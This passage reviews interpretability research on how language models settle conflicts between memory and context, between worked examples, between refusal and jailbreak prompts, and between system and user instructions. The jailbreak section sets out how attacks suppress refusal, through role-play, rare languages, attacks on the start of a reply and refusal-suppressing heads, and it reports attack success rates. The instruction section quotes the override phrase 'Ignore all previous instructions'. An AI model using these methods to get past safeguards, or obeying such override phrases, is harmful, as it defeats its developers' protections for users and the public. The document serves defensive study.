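P4 requires that a component and its multiplier, chosen on one set of conflicts, also work unchanged on a different kind of conflict. Success on the same kind of conflict with new countries shows only that the effect isn't specific to the examples used for tuning. Even success on a different kind of conflict might come from a component that suppresses copying wherever it occurs.

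Several controls guard against false positives:

- **Surface features.** A probe may pick up a difference in wording instead of a conflict. A classifier that gets only the length, vocabulary and word positions of each prompt shows how far such differences go.
- **Shuffled labels.** A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples whatever their labels. If it predicts new examples no better than a probe trained on randomly reassigned labels, it has found nothing.
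- **Random directions and heads.** Steering along a random direction of the same length, or altering random heads in the same layers, shows what any disturbance of that size would do.
- **Coherence.** A model that has stopped making sense has also stopped copying. Researchers check perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, and count the answers that match neither side.

### The first experiments

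Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose training data is public. Their 62,992 prompts paired each country with every wrong capital. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often the model gave its true capital. They also measured how much each of the model's 384 attention heads contributed to the margin between the two answers, and chose one in layer 15 that favoured the memorised answer.

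Rescaling this one head made the model give the copied answer as much as 88% of the time. On the full set of prompts, a multiplier of −0.7 raised copied answers from 26% to 86% and cut memorised ones from 43% to 4%. But a negative multiplier reverses the head's output rather than just removing it, so the output then counts against the true capital. The result therefore shows that the head can change the outcome, but not that it normally decides it.

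The head also looks like part of recall. It mainly promotes geographical words, and the same multiplier failed on CounterFact, a dataset with many other kinds of fact. Both copied and memorised answers became rarer there. Pushing the model toward memorised answers was harder, and the best setting raised them only to about 50%.

*Competition of Mechanisms* had more success in that direction. It used 10,000 prompts on varied subjects. One, for example, redefines the iPhone as a Google product and then asks who developed it. GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights, favoured the false answer in 96% of the prompts. Two attention heads in the last two layers accounted for about 70% of the total contribution against that answer. Both attended to the false word and lowered its score, but did little to raise the true word's score. Multiplying their attention to the false word by 5 increased true answers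 from 4% to 50%, although this changed only 2 of 33,264 attention values.

### What the heads do

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect and then tested whether these two heads detect falsehoods or oppose copying in general, using prompts in which the statement to be repeated was true. Multiplying the heads' attention by 10 pushed the share of correct answers below 70% in GPT-2, which should not happen if the heads oppose only falsehoods. Altering random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by similar amounts had little effect. The equivalent heads in Pythia-6.9B had a similar effect to those in GPT-2. The heads therefore seem to oppose copying whether the statement is true or false.

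Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Apple A5" does for a question about who developed that chip. With the multiplier at 10, GPT-2 answered 71% of these prompts correctly but only 23% of the others. In those others, 45% of its answers were neither the true word nor the false one. With the false word suppressed, GPT-2 seems often to have copied the right one from the subject's name. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. In prompts without them, the intervention raised its correct answers from about 30% to about 40%.

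The heads' roles also depend on the subject matter. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a researcher would overlook the head by checking only its average contribution.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can reverse while the facts stay the same. They tested the four heads in Gemma-2B whose removal most increased copying after a single false sentence. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent false paragraph, removing two of the four reduced copying instead.

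The effects of removing individual heads were also not additive. With a false paragraph, removing one head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing three raised it to 0.24. Removing ten raised it only to 0.14, although each removal helped on its own. A head's effect depends on its input from earlier layers, so removing one head can change what later heads do.

This counts against the simplest version of P1, in which some heads recall and others copy. The two tendencies might still be separate in another way, such as different directions in the output of the same heads. But a label like "memory head", based on one kind of prompt, isn't good evidence that they are separate.

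### Copying is easier to induce than recall

*To Copy or Not to Copy* compares the two directions of control in three models with one to two billion weights. The researchers put a wrong answer either in a false claim about the subject or in an irrelevant sentence. One irrelevant sentence, about growing beetroot in Dublin, accompanied a question about which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica). Their arbitration vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of context.

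Scaling this vector by 3 was enough to make the models copy from vague contexts that they would otherwise have ignored. This worked at the position of the subject, the wrong answer or the last token, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall required scaling the vector by 30, worked only at the position of the wrong answer, and sharply raised perplexity. In one of the two test sets, Gemma2-2B then gave the true answer to 66% of the questions, up from almost none. At a scale of 100, the text became incoherent whether the vector was used to promote copying or recall.

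Some of this asymmetry may come from the prompt's instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there. But Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry without such an instruction, when they rescaled heads instead of steering. Copying is probably easier to induce because the word to be copied is already in the context, whereas recall requires the network to retrieve the fact and overcome the competing word's influence.

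Steering at the last token reduced copying but didn't bring back the memorised answer. The model had apparently settled the contest earlier and at another position, before the layerwise margin at the last token could show it.

### Competitors or an arbiter?

None of these components looks much like an arbiter. The head in layer 15 helps supply geographical answers, so reversing it disrupts recall. The two heads in GPT-2 weaken copying in general. The arbitration vector restores recall by disrupting attention to the wrong answer. Because it comes from comparing relevant with irrelevant sentences, it may represent relevance more than a choice between sources. All three seem to change the strength s of one competitor rather than its weight.

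Strength also explains much ordinary behaviour. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when memory and context are both active, each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowers the odds that the model follows the context by 31% to 40%. Fouilhé and colleagues found no such effect of frequency in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, possibly because its training data covers even obscure countries well.

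Li and colleagues came closer to showing P3 with a method called JuICE, which runs the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that have a consistent effect across kinds of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. This avoids the problem of one intervention changing what the next head does. In Llama 2 7B, averaged over six kinds of fact, JuICE raised the share of true answers from 25.9% to 82.5% when the prompt contained a false sentence, and from 0.2% to 83.0% when it contained a false paragraph. On prompts without a false statement, accuracy barely changed, from 82.5% to 82.2%. An earlier method that removed heads had also shifted the outcome in Gemma-2B, but it lowered accuracy on prompts without a false statement from 78% to 61%.

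JuICE changed which tendency won without changing the recall baseline, which is half of what P3 requires. P3 also requires that the model can still copy when it has nothing to recall. Testing the model on questions about invented countries, with JuICE applied, would reveal whether the method works by impairing copying. If it does, the effect would be another change in strength. Accuracy is also a coarse baseline, so it could hide a change in the strength of recall.

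The same paper gives a mathematical example of how a network could arbitrate without a separate component that makes the choice. In a simplified two-layer transformer, a single attention head both copies and recalls. The head's attention over all positions adds up to 1, so more attention to one word leaves less for the rest. C₁ determines how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied, and C₃ how strongly it then writes that word as the answer. C₂ determines how strongly it attends to the subject of the fact, and C₄ how strongly it then writes the recalled answer. The model copies if e^C₁ · C₃ is greater than e^C₂ · C₄, and recalls the fact if it is smaller.

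Suppose C₁ = 5, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 3 and C₄ = 2, and the prompt contains nine other words that each get a weight of 1 before the head normalizes its attention. Copying alone gives its answer a score of 148/157 × 1, or 0.94. Recall alone gives 20/29 × 2, or 1.38, so recall is stronger on its own. But in the conflict, the products are 148 × 1 = 148 for copying and 20 × 2 = 40 for recall, and copying wins because it takes most of the attention. The solo strengths predict the wrong winner, so this network arbitrates.

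*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence for something like an arbiter. Its prompts included an instruction to prioritize either the user's claim or the model's own answer. The researchers kept the input fixed and injected small amounts of a belief into the model's activations to raise an internal measure of conflict. They report that this made the model defer to the instruction.

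The test compares how often answers flip when they go against the instruction and when they already follow it. An arbiter that responds to conflict would make the first group flip more often, but so might plain addition. An answer that goes against the instruction presumably has a narrower margin, because the instruction pulls against it, so the same push would flip more of these answers even in a network with no arbiter. Matching the two groups by margin would help distinguish the two explanations.

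### Conflicting demonstrations

It is hard to tell what decides a contest between memory and context, because the two differ in so many ways. A contest between two parts of the same prompt is easier to interpret. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models worked examples with a hidden arithmetic operator, such as "2 ? 3 = 5", followed by a new problem. All the examples might use addition except one that uses multiplication. Models can only guess the operator without examples, so memory doesn't help them. Each example is also equally good evidence.

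Across this task and a similar one with invented words, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. The drop persisted when the prompt had seven good examples and only one bad one. When a bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one in Qwen3-4B, the new answer followed the bad example's operator 81% of the time. Probes detected both operators in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed almost no sign of either until late in the network.

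Jiao and colleagues therefore propose that the network first creates the conflict and later resolves it. For the first phase, they looked for heads that attend mostly to certain positions in the list of examples and whose output changes a lot when the example at that position is bad. These "vulnerability heads" lie mainly in the early and middle layers. For the second phase, they used attribution to find heads whose support for the right operator drops most when a bad example appears. Most of these "susceptible heads" are in late layers.

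In relative terms, disabling a few vulnerability heads improved accuracy by up to 11%, and disabling susceptible heads improved it by up to 10%. Disabling random heads lowered it slightly. The gains varied between models, and in Qwen3-4B disabling either kind improved accuracy by no more than 2%. Disabling vulnerability heads also reduced the effect of a bad example on the most susceptible heads, so the vulnerability heads, which come earlier in the model, seem to influence the later susceptible heads.

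This separates the cause of a conflict from its resolution more clearly than the work on memory does, but the susceptible heads may not be an arbiter. A late head may give the right operator less support only because it passes on what earlier layers have already mixed up. Late components also write the answer in an additive model, which needs no arbiter. The case for an arbiter would be stronger if altering these heads changed which operator wins without making either operator harder for probes to detect or worsening the model's performance when all the examples agree on one operator.

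The susceptible heads do provide some evidence for P4. In Qwen3-4B, the top 20 for the arithmetic task and the top 20 for the invented-word task shared 10 heads, far more than expected by chance. The vulnerability heads shared 4. Disabling the ten most susceptible heads identified on the invented-word task improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by an average of 3.8% across the models. However, both tasks involve inferring a rule from examples, so this result only shows transfer between similar tasks.

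## Jailbreaks as a contest between refusal and compliance

The view of jailbreaks as a contest comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traces them to two faults in safety training: competing objectives, which do involve a contest, and mismatched generalization, which does not.

Jailbreaks can arise when an attacker writes a prompt that makes refusal conflict with both text prediction and instruction following. Wei and colleagues suggest that such a prompt works in two steps. First, the tendency to follow instructions lowers the scores of the words that usually open a refusal. Then, once the reply has begun another way, the tendency to continue text makes a sudden refusal unlikely. To test this explanation, they altered the part of the prompt that should create the conflict, and GPT-4 stopped giving the forbidden answers.

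Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to understand and carry out a request in a form for which it never saw a refusal. If the request activates no tendency to refuse, it is not a conflict case for the model, and P2 is false. Giving refusal more weight would not help, because the weight would be multiplying an activation of zero.

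Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts given to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. But Wei and colleagues could see only the models' replies, which don't show whether the tendency to refuse was outweighed or never triggered. They argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because competing objectives follow from what developers train for, and a larger model may acquire abilities faster than safety training can cover them.

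### When refusal barely starts

Harmful requests in languages that are rare on the web, such as Khmer and Yoruba, should be a clear case of mismatched generalization. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages and 43.9% in the six rarest. They also answered most harmless requests in the rare languages, so they had not simply become erratic.

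The researchers then took a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the common languages and applied it to the others. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher along this direction than a harmless one at least 85% of the time, so the models had evidently detected something about the harm even where they did not refuse. However, harmful requests in rare languages scored lower than those in common ones. Adding more of the direction restored many refusals, and the rarer languages needed a larger amount.

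So refusal was weak here but not absent, and a lower s(refuse) explains the result without any change in weighting. The test may also have been too easy. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts, applied them to other languages, and found that the representation of harm does get worse in rarer languages when the harmless prompts are harder to tell from the harmful ones.

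### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the competitors themselves. They compared two versions of each harmful request, a clean one that the model normally refuses and a jailbreak that engages its tendency to continue text. To find the attention heads responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that here swaps one head's activation between the two runs. They scored each head by

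Δ = D(clean ‖ jailbreak) − D(clean ‖ patched)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. If the jailbreak run is 2.0 away from the clean run, and swapping one head reduces the distance to 1.5, the head scores 0.5.

The paper describes putting the head's jailbreak activation into the clean run. Done that way, a head that did nothing would leave the clean probabilities unchanged and get the highest possible score. The researchers presumably put the clean activation into the jailbreak run instead, because the score makes sense only in that direction.

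In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most heads hardly mattered, and the influential ones lay mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. Deng and colleagues set the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one at a time. If the attack then succeeded more often, they called the head a safety head. If it succeeded less often, they called it a continuation head. Finally, they multiplied the outputs of up to three heads of one kind by 5 and measured how often the jailbreak succeeded on three sets of harmful requests:

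| Test set | No change | 1 safety head | 3 safety heads | 1 continuation head | 3 continuation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 53.9% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 21% | 16% | 53% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 41% | 16% | 88% | 92% |

The fall in the success rate from 16.0% to 4.4% is some evidence for P2. Multiplication can only enlarge a contribution that already exists, so the safety heads must have been contributing something on the prompts where the jailbreak had succeeded. The zeroing experiment doesn't show that refusal was active on those prompts, because the extra successes from zeroing a safety head come from prompts that the model was still refusing. Measuring the margin on the prompts where the jailbreak had already succeeded would show whether refusal was active there.

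The names "safety head" and "continuation head" are partly circular, because Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by the behavior that the heads are supposed to explain. A control with random heads gives the names more support. The researchers steered the model by adding to its ordinary logits the difference between the logits from a run with amplified safety heads and those from a run with amplified continuation heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%, while the same method with random heads cut it only to 53%.

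They then trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success on MaliciousInstruct fell from 68% to 5%, while scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following changed by less than one percentage point. This resembles P3, because the outcome changed while the ability to follow instructions barely changed. But the training may have just strengthened refusal. Ruling that out would require showing that the model's scores for refusing a plain harmful request stayed the same.

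Both models have only about 7 billion weights, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. The researchers also cut every reply off after 32 tokens, too early to see whether a model that starts to comply goes on to give real help or switches to refusing. Many replies also mix refusal and compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores whether a reply endorses a harmful aim separately from whether it gives usable help, since a reply can warn against something and still explain how to do it.

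*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about Llama-2-7B-Chat by searching for the circuit, or set of connections, that produces an affirmative first word. The most important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the attacker's text together, and the researchers took this as support for competing objectives. But a component can attend to all three without weighing them against one another. Removing the circuit only while the model generated the first token raised refusals to 80% on one set of jailbreaks, compared with 30% when the researchers inserted a random token instead. When they removed it for the whole reply, the model wrote nonsense.

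### Recognition, link or choice

For a model to refuse, it must represent the request as harmful, this information must activate the tendency to refuse, and that tendency must outweigh the tendency to comply. A jailbreak can interfere at any of these stages, but there is a contest only if the first two succeed. P2 is false if the model fails to represent the harm, or if it represents the harm but this doesn't activate the tendency to refuse.

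Early work on refusal didn't draw this distinction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction from every layer and position largely disabled refusal, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, but steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't.

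Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognition of harm from refusal by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for requests the model accepts. The model seems to represent harmfulness at the earlier position and determine its response by the later one.

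To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, the researchers asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing harm required an affirmative word. For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

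In the comments on the LessWrong post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mostly elicit the words of a refusal. This weakens the case for the label "refusal" more than the evidence that the model encodes the two separately, since only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm.

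Deng and colleagues used the same test to find out what their safety heads do. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, zeroing these heads lowered the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, so the heads help it recognize harm. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, zeroing them changed nothing, but multiplying them by 5 lowered the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model began refusing instead of answering yes. The safety heads in Qwen thus help produce the refusal.

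Jailbreaks also differ in which internal signals they suppress. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of attack. One suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, and the third suppressed both. Under the second attack, the model complied even though the refusal direction was active. Another tendency may have outweighed refusal, which would be a contest, or activity along this direction may not be enough to produce a refusal.

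The harmfulness signal came back while the model was writing its reply, though only moderately for the attack that had suppressed both signals. By then the model had begun to comply, and the signal may have reflected the harmful text the model had already written more than a delayed judgement of the request.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, provide the most detailed evidence about the link between recognition and refusal. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. The difference between the average activations for the two groups is a vector, r for plain requests and d for requests inside a role-play. They measured how much of the plain difference survived as

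(d · r) / (r · r)

which is 1 if the role-play leaves the difference as it was and 0 if nothing remains along that direction.

On AdvBench, in the three models where they could compare successful and failed attacks, between 0.75 and 0.80 of the difference survived at the request itself when the attack succeeded. At the tokens just before the reply, only 0.09 to 0.14 survived, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused. The models had kept the information about harm, but little of it showed up where the reply begins. This points to the link, and it makes P2 doubtful for these prompts, since refusal seems to have been only faintly active. (Except in one model, the plain prompts also had a system message that the role-plays lacked. The exception, Gemma, showed the same pattern.)

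Parts of the role-play had larger effects together than alone. An additive model also predicts this, so it isn't evidence against addition. Suppose refusal leads by a margin of 4, and each of two parts of the role-play lowers the margin by 3. The first part raises the probability of compliance from 2% to 27%, and the second then raises it to 88%. Both parts lower the margin equally, but the second changes the probability more because the two sides are closer when it is added.

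Editing the activations just before the reply restored refusal, but not selectively. One edit increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so that edit fails the test for P3. A narrower intervention in Llama-3.1-8B reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points by replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those from a prompt without one part of the role-play. The opposite swap raised compliance by only 20.5 points, and further tests did not reveal a path from these heads to the refusal. The heads influence the outcome but may not be the link that the role-play weakens.

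*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies an attack that comes closer to a real contest. It acts only on the beginning of the reply, so it cannot alter what the model has already computed about the request. The attack cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, even though a probe rated the requests it now answered just as harmful as before. When Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, the model was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with a stronger harm signal. A contest between tendencies of varying strength would produce this pattern, but 70 requests is a small sample.

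Kwon also restored some refusals by adding the harmfulness direction during the reply. Adding it to the first half brought the refusal rate back to 42%, while adding it to the second half brought it to only 6%, even at double strength. Whether the model refuses is apparently settled early in the reply, but not at a single token.

To identify the tendency that competes with refusal, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the attacker's text. In a base model with no safety training, this lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. The base model had no trained refusal for the attack to disable, so the attack must work largely through the ordinary tendency to continue text. This is good evidence for one half of P1, because it shows that the tendency exists without refusal.

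### Do models deliberate about the conflict?

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, accepts that many jailbreaks involve conflicts between norms but doubts that anything in the model resolves these conflicts properly. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but in some situations no reply can be all three. Millière argues that the most effective attacks create such situations, or hide the conflict by making one of the norms seem irrelevant.

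People face similar conflicts. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who has promised to be somewhere but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. The promise creates a duty that holds unless something outweighs it, and the person can work out that preventing the accident matters more. Con artists exploit such conflicts too, for instance by posing as a colleague who urgently needs access to confidential files. They often succeed when the victim is tired or rushed, but an employee who stops to think can ask what would happen if the story were false.

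According to Millière, preference training doesn't give models this ability. It only reinforces dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways, so the model follows "whichever disposition is most strongly activated by the specific wording". This account includes P1 and P2 but rules out P3, because strength alone determines which disposition wins. On this view, jailbreaks succeed because the model has no arbiter, rather than a faulty one. To deliberate, a model would have to detect conflicts between norms in unfamiliar situations, judge how much each norm matters there, weigh the norms against each other and act on the result.

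One objection is that models fall for these attacks because they fail to notice that the attacker's story is absurd. Millière replies that some successful stories are quite plausible, and that the conflict would remain even if they were true. He adds that models can usually spot an absurd story when asked about it, but a model that can do this may still miss the absurdity during the attack. The results of Chua and colleagues suggest that some attacks do suppress recognition, in which case the model would have nothing to deliberate about.

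Models that write out their reasoning should be the best test of the argument, since they could use it to deliberate. Millière found that one of them, DeepSeek R1, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and complied anyway. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from four such models. A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning already predicted whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, while the word at that position predicted almost nothing.

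The researchers also stopped the reasoning at various points and generated several answers from each. After the first fifth of the reasoning, answers generated from the same point nearly always agreed. Some reasoning swung between refusing and complying, but in about 74% of these swings, the model was already at least 95% likely to give one of the two outcomes. The reasoning therefore often looked like deliberation when the outcome was nearly settled. These experiments did not focus on jailbreaks, however, and many of the requests may have been easy to decide immediately.

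Replacing a model's written reasoning can still change its answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steered a reasoning model away from refusal. Steering alone produced compliance in 39% to 43% of cases, and compliance rose to 94% when the model also wrote new reasoning under steering. With that reasoning pasted in and the steering switched off, compliance was still 48%. This is compatible with the previous finding if a model's own reasoning usually agrees with its initial leaning and helps to maintain it.

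Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and followed its score token by token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal, and weakening about 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%. Models with better safety training, including Qwen3-Thinking and a Phi model, showed little or no drop, which may be why Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome so early in models from the same families.

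The drop fits Millière's complaint that a model can register a concern without acting on it. It also suggests that refusal was active until other heads suppressed it, as P2 requires. Testing P3 would require checking whether the model still answers harmless requests as readily after those heads are weakened.

### Which premises survive

The evidence supports P1 only in part. Recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes, but P1 is about refusing and complying. Kwon's work on a base model shows that continuation can work without refusal, but the trade-off that appears when researchers steer refusal looks more like a single scale with a movable threshold. Chua and colleagues trained a model to refuse more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests by tying the harmfulness and refusal directions together, but a model with a single scale could do the same if it estimated harm better.

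P2 is true of only some jailbreaks. It is best supported when the attack acts on the reply, or when attention heads that favor refusal still contribute as the model complies. It is false when the model never detects the harm, and probably also in role-plays where the model detects the harm but the role-play keeps that from activating refusal.

P3 remains unproven. Most successful interventions can be explained by a stronger tendency to refuse or a weaker tendency to continue, and some clearly changed how the model treats harmless requests. P4 has little support even among jailbreaks alone, because different jailbreaks act at different stages. Repairing the link between recognizing harm and refusing would not help a model that had missed the harm, and better recognition would not stop an attack that works after the model has recognized the harm.

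## Conflicts between system and user instructions

When a system prompt calls for JSON and the user asks for prose, researchers can study the conflict without two problems that complicate the study of refusal. Researchers who study refusal have to judge whether a reply is harmful, and they can hardly observe refusal without some opposing tendency to comply. In the JSON example, a model can easily follow either instruction alone, a few lines of code can check which one it followed, and developers have already decided which one should take priority.

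OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec gave the developer's instructions precedence over the user's, as *Control Illusion* (2025) points out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses a longer ranking, from highest to lowest: the system prompt, the user, the earlier conversation, and the output of tools, such as an email the model has opened. Before a model can apply any ranking, it has to work out which messages are instructions. For example, an emailed question about a release date is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it becomes a request if the user wants the emails answered. It may then conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details.

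### Which side wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested 41 pairs of conflicting instructions covering language, formatting, word choice, tone, grammar and content. They tested each pair in both arrangements, so the instruction to use JSON, for example, sometimes came from the system and sometimes from the user. With 50 tasks and five wordings of each side's instruction, each model received 114,800 prompts, including the controls.

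A model may follow the system prompt only because it comes first, so its compliance rate, which ranged from 10% to 96% across models, doesn't show how much the system prompt's authority affects its behavior. The researchers therefore used their same-channel control, which puts both instructions in a single user message, to measure how often the model followed the first one. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which the model followed the same instruction when it came from the system prompt, and called the difference the System Authority Delta. If a model follows an instruction 40% of the time in the user message and 70% of the time in the system prompt, the delta is +30 percentage points.

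| Model | System Authority Delta (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

Three models follow an instruction more often when it comes from the system prompt, three follow it less often, and for the other two the source makes little difference. Gemma-3-27B is one of those two. An obvious explanation is that the software that formats its conversations has no separate place for a system prompt and pastes it into the user's message. Gemma mentioned the contradiction in about a third of its replies, far more than any other model, but still gave the system prompt almost no extra priority.

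The effect of the instructions' wording also varied by model. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time, while the three hierarchy-respecting models showed no comparable drop. Stressing in the system prompt that it took priority raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but barely raised it in Llama-3.1-8B.

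The delta comes close to testing P3, since only the source of an instruction changes and every model follows instructions from either source at least 94% of the time when they are given alone. But rates that high can hide a weaker response to the system prompt than to the user. A test with vaguer instructions, which the model follows only about 70% of the time when they are given alone, would show whether the source affects the conflict more than strength predicts.

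### Reading the outcome and changing it

Although Llama-3.1-8B rarely obeys the system prompt in these conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%). A classifier that received only the pair of instructions, the style of wording and the arrangement reached 80%, and probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The best probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, although only one of these two models respects the hierarchy.

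The comparison with 80% probably makes the probe look better than it is. The simpler classifier added up separate scores for the pair, the wording and the arrangement, so it could not represent a model that writes prose whether the system or the user asks for it. Such a model obeys the system in one arrangement of the JSON pair and the user in the other, and for another pair the arrangements might be reversed. A classifier that scored each combination of pair and arrangement might well have done better.

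Even a perfect probe would not have identified an arbiter because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that produces both outcomes must represent the difference somewhere. The best probe read activations from layer 26 of 32 at the last token of the prompt, just before the first word of the reply. By then, the model may already have been preparing to output an opening brace. The probe could therefore have been detecting the outcome of a conflict resolved in earlier layers or at earlier positions.

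Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether any such direction affects the outcome by steering Llama-3.1-8B on four of the pairs: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each pair at layer 12 and steered along the average of the four directions. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, the average direction reached 39.5%, while the four separate directions reached only 11% to 26%. Averaging may cancel what is specific to each pair, such as JSON or verb tense, and keep what the conflicts have in common.

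The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%, and it also caused refusals and repetition. It comes from the formula

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two outcomes and Σ describes how the activations vary around those averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes the direction better for prediction because it corrects for variation that has nothing to do with the outcome, but this can make it worse for steering.

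Suppose one activation is x = d + n, where d is +1 if the model will follow the system instruction and −1 if it will follow the user instruction, and n depends on the topic. Another activation is y = n. Subtracting y from x cancels n and gives d exactly, so a good probe uses the direction (1, −1). Steering along that direction raises x, which may favor the system instruction, but it also lowers y, which disturbs the model's record of the topic without affecting which instruction it follows.

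The successful direction may not represent the system's authority either. When the system prompt demanded plain text and the user wanted JSON, steering made the model obey the system prompt in 85% of coherent replies. When the system prompt demanded JSON and the user wanted plain text, compliance with the system prompt stayed near zero. Steering may therefore have strengthened the tendency to write plain text, whoever asked for it. Tense showed the same one-sided pattern, though the program that checked tense also made mistakes, such as accepting a future-tense reply as present tense. Steering helped the model obey the system prompt in both arrangements only for lists and greetings, as it should if it changes the weight of the system prompt.

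P3 has some support for those two pairs, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered the model only on conflicts, so the solo baselines under steering are missing.

### One process or several?

P4 requires that one process settle many kinds of conflict, and the probe results give little evidence of that, even among instructions about style. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of conflict and tested them on the others. Balanced accuracy averaged 50% in Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b. Even within the category the probes were trained on, it was only 68% and 65% respectively, so the scores of over 90% for all categories together may partly reflect the probes telling categories apart.

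*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) extended the benchmark from *Control Illusion* to about 120,000 prompts that varied the source of authority, and ran them on Llama-3.1-8B. In some prompts, the system instruction conflicted with the user's. The rest put both conflicting instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of professionals. Zeng trained probes to predict which instruction the model would follow in each kind of conflict. The probe directions for the three kinds of social conflict were similar to one another, but the direction for conflicts between system and user was nearly perpendicular to all of them.

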